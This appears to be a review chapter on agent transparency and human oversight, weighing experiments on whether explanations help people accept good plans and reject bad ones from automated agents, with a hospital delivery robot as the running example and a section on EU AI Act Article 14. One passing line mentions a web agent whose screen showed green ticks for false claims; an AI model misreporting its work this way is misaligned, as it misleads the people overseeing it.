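### Why volunteers may not stand in for operators

Experience could make explanations either more or less useful. A nurse who knows that the battery gauge is faulty can question a figure that a volunteer would accept. But if the robot has worked well for months, she may have stopped checking. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when she needs to step in. Experiments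 rarely reproduce it, because an agent that almost never fails gives researchers too few failures to study. In the vehicle experiments described below, the agent was wrong on 20% to 38% of missions.

Practice also affects whether explanations help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had novices decide which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an agent. In the second experiment, people who saw the agent's reasoning in their first block of missions did no better than people who saw little of it. In the last block, those who saw the reasoning were better at telling right advice from wrong. A short study of beginners might therefore miss a benefit that operators would get.

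Operators may also have less time for each decision. A volunteer usually judges one plan at a time, while an operator may supervise several machines and also answer messages. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* that supervising more agents raised people's workload and made them less aware of what was going on, although information about the agents helped. The stakes differ too. The students in the vehicle experiments could lose part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. When Tatasciore and colleagues marked some missions as high-risk, participants did not ask to see the agent's reasoning more often.

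Few researchers have tested explanations on trained operators. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used students or other non-experts. Only four used people with relevant experience: one used licensed nuclear operators, one airline pilots and two car drivers.

### Three levels of information

Most of this research uses the word "transparency" for information about what an automated system is doing and why. The most influential account of what information to show is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model builds on a theory that divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. It proposes a matching level of information for each.

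| Level | What the system shows | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "Delivering the medicine, then the samples" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it considered | "All three deliveries need 12 units and the battery holds 10" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "One unit should be left at the end, but a slow lift could use it up" |

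Most of the explanations described earlier, such as those about conflicts between goals, belong to level 2. Level 3 explanations show a nurse where a plan might go wrong, which she can't learn from the plan itself, even if it is valid.

All the experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues added information cumulatively, so people who saw level 3 also saw levels 1 and 2. If they did better, the cause could have been either the kind of information or the amount.

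Researchers first tested whether the levels improve situation awareness. In one series of experiments, people watched a simulated robotic mule carry supplies for a squad of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, found no effect on situation awareness or workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later experiment in which people who saw the mule's predictions as well as its reasons understood its behaviour better and were better at predicting what it would do. Also showing its uncertainty brought no further gain.

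Better situation awareness doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. The most relevant experiments for plan approval are therefore those in which people had to accept or reject a plan.

### Choosing between an agent's two plans

The best-known of these experiments is reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). College students directed unmanned vehicles from a simulated control station. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Students completed eight missions at each of three levels of information, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level.

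At the lowest level, students saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed. The highest level added uncertainty, for example a note that fog might affect speed in ways the agent couldn't predict. The table uses the results reported in Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The last column gives the acceptance gap (good plans accepted minus bad plans accepted).

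| Information shown | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 31 points |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 54 points |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 70 points |

Giving students reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing them uncertainty as well raised correct rejections by another 14 points but hardly changed how often they accepted good plans. Neither workload nor response time increased.

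This is the strongest result in favour of the model, but it depends on why the agent was wrong. Its mistakes came from outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which the students had received in messages. The explanations were always accurate, so a student who read that the agent was unsure about the fog could compare that with what she knew. In the hospital, a nurse who has heard that the lift is slow today could do the same when she reads that a slow lift could use up the last unit of battery.

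Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. Students again did best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but they took significantly longer to decide. Bhaskara notes that an early account of the results, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), did not report whether the differences in correct acceptances were statistically significant. That account found that people seemed to consider the screen less usable when it showed uncertainty, although they performed better when it did. Operators' complaints about such a screen are therefore a weak reason to remove the information.

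Adding more information to an explanation can also undo its benefit. In another series of experiments, an agent called RoboLeader suggested changes to the route of a military convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer suggestions that they should have rejected. When it also stated how old the fog report was, they did about as badly as people who saw no reason. The age of the report was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. The people who saw only the reason performed best and reported less trust than the group that also saw the report's age.

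That result came from people who knew little about the alternative route. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the effect of the reasons depended on how inclined they said they were to rely on machines. Those who were less inclined coped better with the extra information.

### When the display repeats the agent's mistake

A group of Australian researchers has run a longer series of experiments with a similar task. An agent called the Recommender compares two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them, then recommends one. Weather and other conditions on the map change these figures, and the importance of each varies by mission. The participant accepts the recommendation or chooses the other vehicle.

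The basic display shows how much weight the Recommender gives each figure. The fuller display adds a graph of its calculations, including the conditions it took into account, and puts a green border around the better vehicle on each measure. If the Recommender fails to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain is missing from the graph. Participants can find the error by comparing the graph with the map, but the green border may be around the wrong vehicle.

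In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each decision. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the Recommender more, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined the results of six experiments with this task, including two new ones, and found the same pattern. On average, the fuller display increased correct acceptances but not correct rejections, and made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

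This improvement could disappoint a hospital. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed rounds are good, and explanations raise a nurse's correct acceptances from 75% to 85% while her correct rejections stay at 60%. She now accepts 68 good rounds instead of 60, so her correct decisions rise from 72 to 80. But she still lets 8 of the 20 bad rounds leave the pharmacy. If wrongly rejecting a good round only wastes a few minutes, while accepting a bad one strands the medicine, the explanations have reduced only the less serious kind of error.

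The table compares the fuller information with the more basic version in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | College students | Higher | Higher | No increase | No increase |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 students | Higher | No change | Lower | Faster |
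| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 students | No clear change | No clear change | Not compared | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 novices | Higher | No change | No clear change | Faster |

The difference in correct rejections may come from the explanations. Mercado and colleagues gave students accurate reasons and pointed out what the agent didn't know. The Australian display reproduced the agent's errors in a tidy graph, much as the green ticks on the web agent's screen repeated its false claims. Checking the display also took work, because on some missions the Recommender made a mistake that didn't affect which vehicle was better, and participants had to judge whether an error mattered. However, the experiments differ in other ways, and no one has yet varied only the accuracy of the explanation.

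Whether explanations help may also depend on how reliable the advice is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff and colleagues, reports an experiment in which more information helped people reject bad advice from an unreliable agent but not from a reliable one. The researchers suggest that people who used the reliable agent didn't examine the information closely enough. If so, explanations may help people least in catching errors by systems that rarely make them.

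Researchers have tried several ways to make people use the information better:

- Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the fuller display when they wanted it. They did so on 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, but were no more accurate than with a fixed display. In the second experiment, 21 of 88 people never chose it.
- In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender stated for some students whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Students rejected more bad advice when its confidence was lower, but they also rejected more good advice, so there was no overall gain.
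- *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback that was meant to help people adjust their trust. It did not make them more accurate.
- *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that people studied the information more closely if the agent made no recommendation. But the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it.

### Reviews of the evidence

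Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency has a promising effect on situation awareness and performance when people respond to proposals or supervise a system, without adding to their workload. The results were less encouraging for people who only watched a system. Two of the 17 experiments found that workload increased. But the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and the review compared the direction of the results without calculating an average effect.

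Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, part of the research for a 2023 thesis, averaged the effect of transparency on performance across ten studies. The result did not show that transparency improves performance on average. The studies used different tasks, so null or negative results in some could have hidden a real benefit in others. Even so, a designer can't expect an explanation to help just because explanations helped elsewhere.

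### Nuclear operators, navigators and pilots

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators in a simulated control room. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the operators' usual displays showed its activity next to the relevant component, along with other information. The operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages told them why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

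In the third experiment, a single agent started up the whole plant. Two extra displays showed its past, current and upcoming actions, along with any alerts. Operators with these displays were no more aware of the situation and no better at reaching the plant's goals. They also noticed fewer deviations and checked the system's information less often. The displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, or made them think the agent had everything under control. The separate screens and the change of agent were introduced together, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference.

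A study of ship navigators had a more positive result. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and shallow water. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. The researchers had observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then developed the screens with five. This preparation may have contributed to the result, although the experiment didn't test this. Interpreting what the system is doing is also only part of deciding when to take over from it.

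The evidence from aviation is mixed. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used advice from an automated system to deal with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked because that advice was right only 25% of the time. In the student experiment with the Recommender, lower-confidence advice was still right 60% of the time, so always rejecting it would have led to worse decisions. An operator therefore needs to know how often the system is right at each level of confidence.

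The clearest negative result comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 qualified US Army aviators on a computer task that involved several jobs at once. When the system estimated that a pilot was overloaded, automation could take over part of the work. In some sessions, the screen showed what the automation was doing and why. The pilot decided whether to hand over the work in some sessions, and in others the automation took over without the pilot's approval.

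Information about the automation increased the pilots' workload (p = 0.002) and made them worse at monitoring the system. They also understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next (p = 0.005). Their trust did not rise significantly. Letting pilots decide when to hand over work improved their understanding and helped them rely on the automation more appropriately. The best combination was a plain screen and a voluntary handover.

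These pilots were not approving plans, and they were doing a laboratory task rather than flying. A nurse who reviews one round before it starts has more time to read, but her situation is closer to theirs if she has to supervise five robots while caring for patients. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the details by default and showing them in particular phases or when a pilot asks. The student experiments give some reason for caution, since people who could choose to see the details often didn't and were no more accurate overall.

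### Explanations in daily use

The people on Earth who schedule the work of NASA's Perseverance rover explain plans as part of their job. The mission's scheduler places activities in order of priority and does not move them afterwards. If a drive, a measurement or a data transfer doesn't fit within the remaining time and energy, the scheduler leaves it out. People can often see when an activity is in the wrong place, but when one is missing, the schedule doesn't show what prevented it.

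In 2020, Agrawal, Chien and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described Crosscheck, a tool that fills this gap. It displays the schedule, identifies the constraints that kept an activity out, and suggests which ones the team could relax before running the scheduler again. The team decides which to relax, since a scientist may prefer shortening one measurement to giving up another.

Crosscheck also has to explain the output of a scheduler that may miss the best schedule because it never moves an activity it has already placed. The scheduler may leave out an activity because of the order in which it considered them, even though a different order would fit them all. A user told only that too little energy was left might ask for more energy when a change of priority would be enough.

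Agrawal and colleagues described Crosscheck as part of the mission's planned operations, which is evidence that engineers with a real schedule to complete thought such explanations were worth building. Their account describes the tool but does not compare how quickly or how well people repaired schedules with and without it, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Software developers who supervise AI agents provide a second example from real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how they oversee the agents, the trouble they have seeing what an agent did, and the rules of thumb they use to work around it. According to the paper, extra oversight aids can improve understanding but also add to the work. The analysis is exploratory, so it can show designers what developers struggle with, but not whether a particular explanation helps developers catch more errors.

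### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as safety in critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety components in some regulated products. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to many of the systems that inspired the experiments above.

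Amendments in 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether the duty covers a hospital's delivery robot would depend on the robot's function and design.

Article 14 lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An explanation screen helps with some of them more than others.

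| What the overseer must be able to do | What an explanation screen contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Some help, if the screen shows uncertainty and doesn't repeat the system's errors |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much (automation bias) | Little, and it may make her more likely to agree |
| Interpret the output correctly | This is its main purpose |
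| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Nothing, unless she also has the controls |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | Nothing, unless she also has a way to stop it |

So an explanation screen alone would not be enough. The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who understands why a round will fail can't prevent the failure if only the pharmacy manager may cancel the round.

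The requirement about automation bias is the hardest to meet through design. A provider could add a warning that the system makes mistakes, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect people from it. Participants in the Australian experiments had more than a warning: they knew the Recommender was imperfect, and they learned after every mission whether its advice had been right. The fuller display still made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

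*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and effort this takes, and whether the system recovers, instead of checking that an approval button exists. It adds that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has notified the person but given them no control. A hospital could test its own setup by planting known faults in some of the robot's rounds during a busy shift and counting how many of those rounds the nurses stop before the robot leaves the pharmacy.
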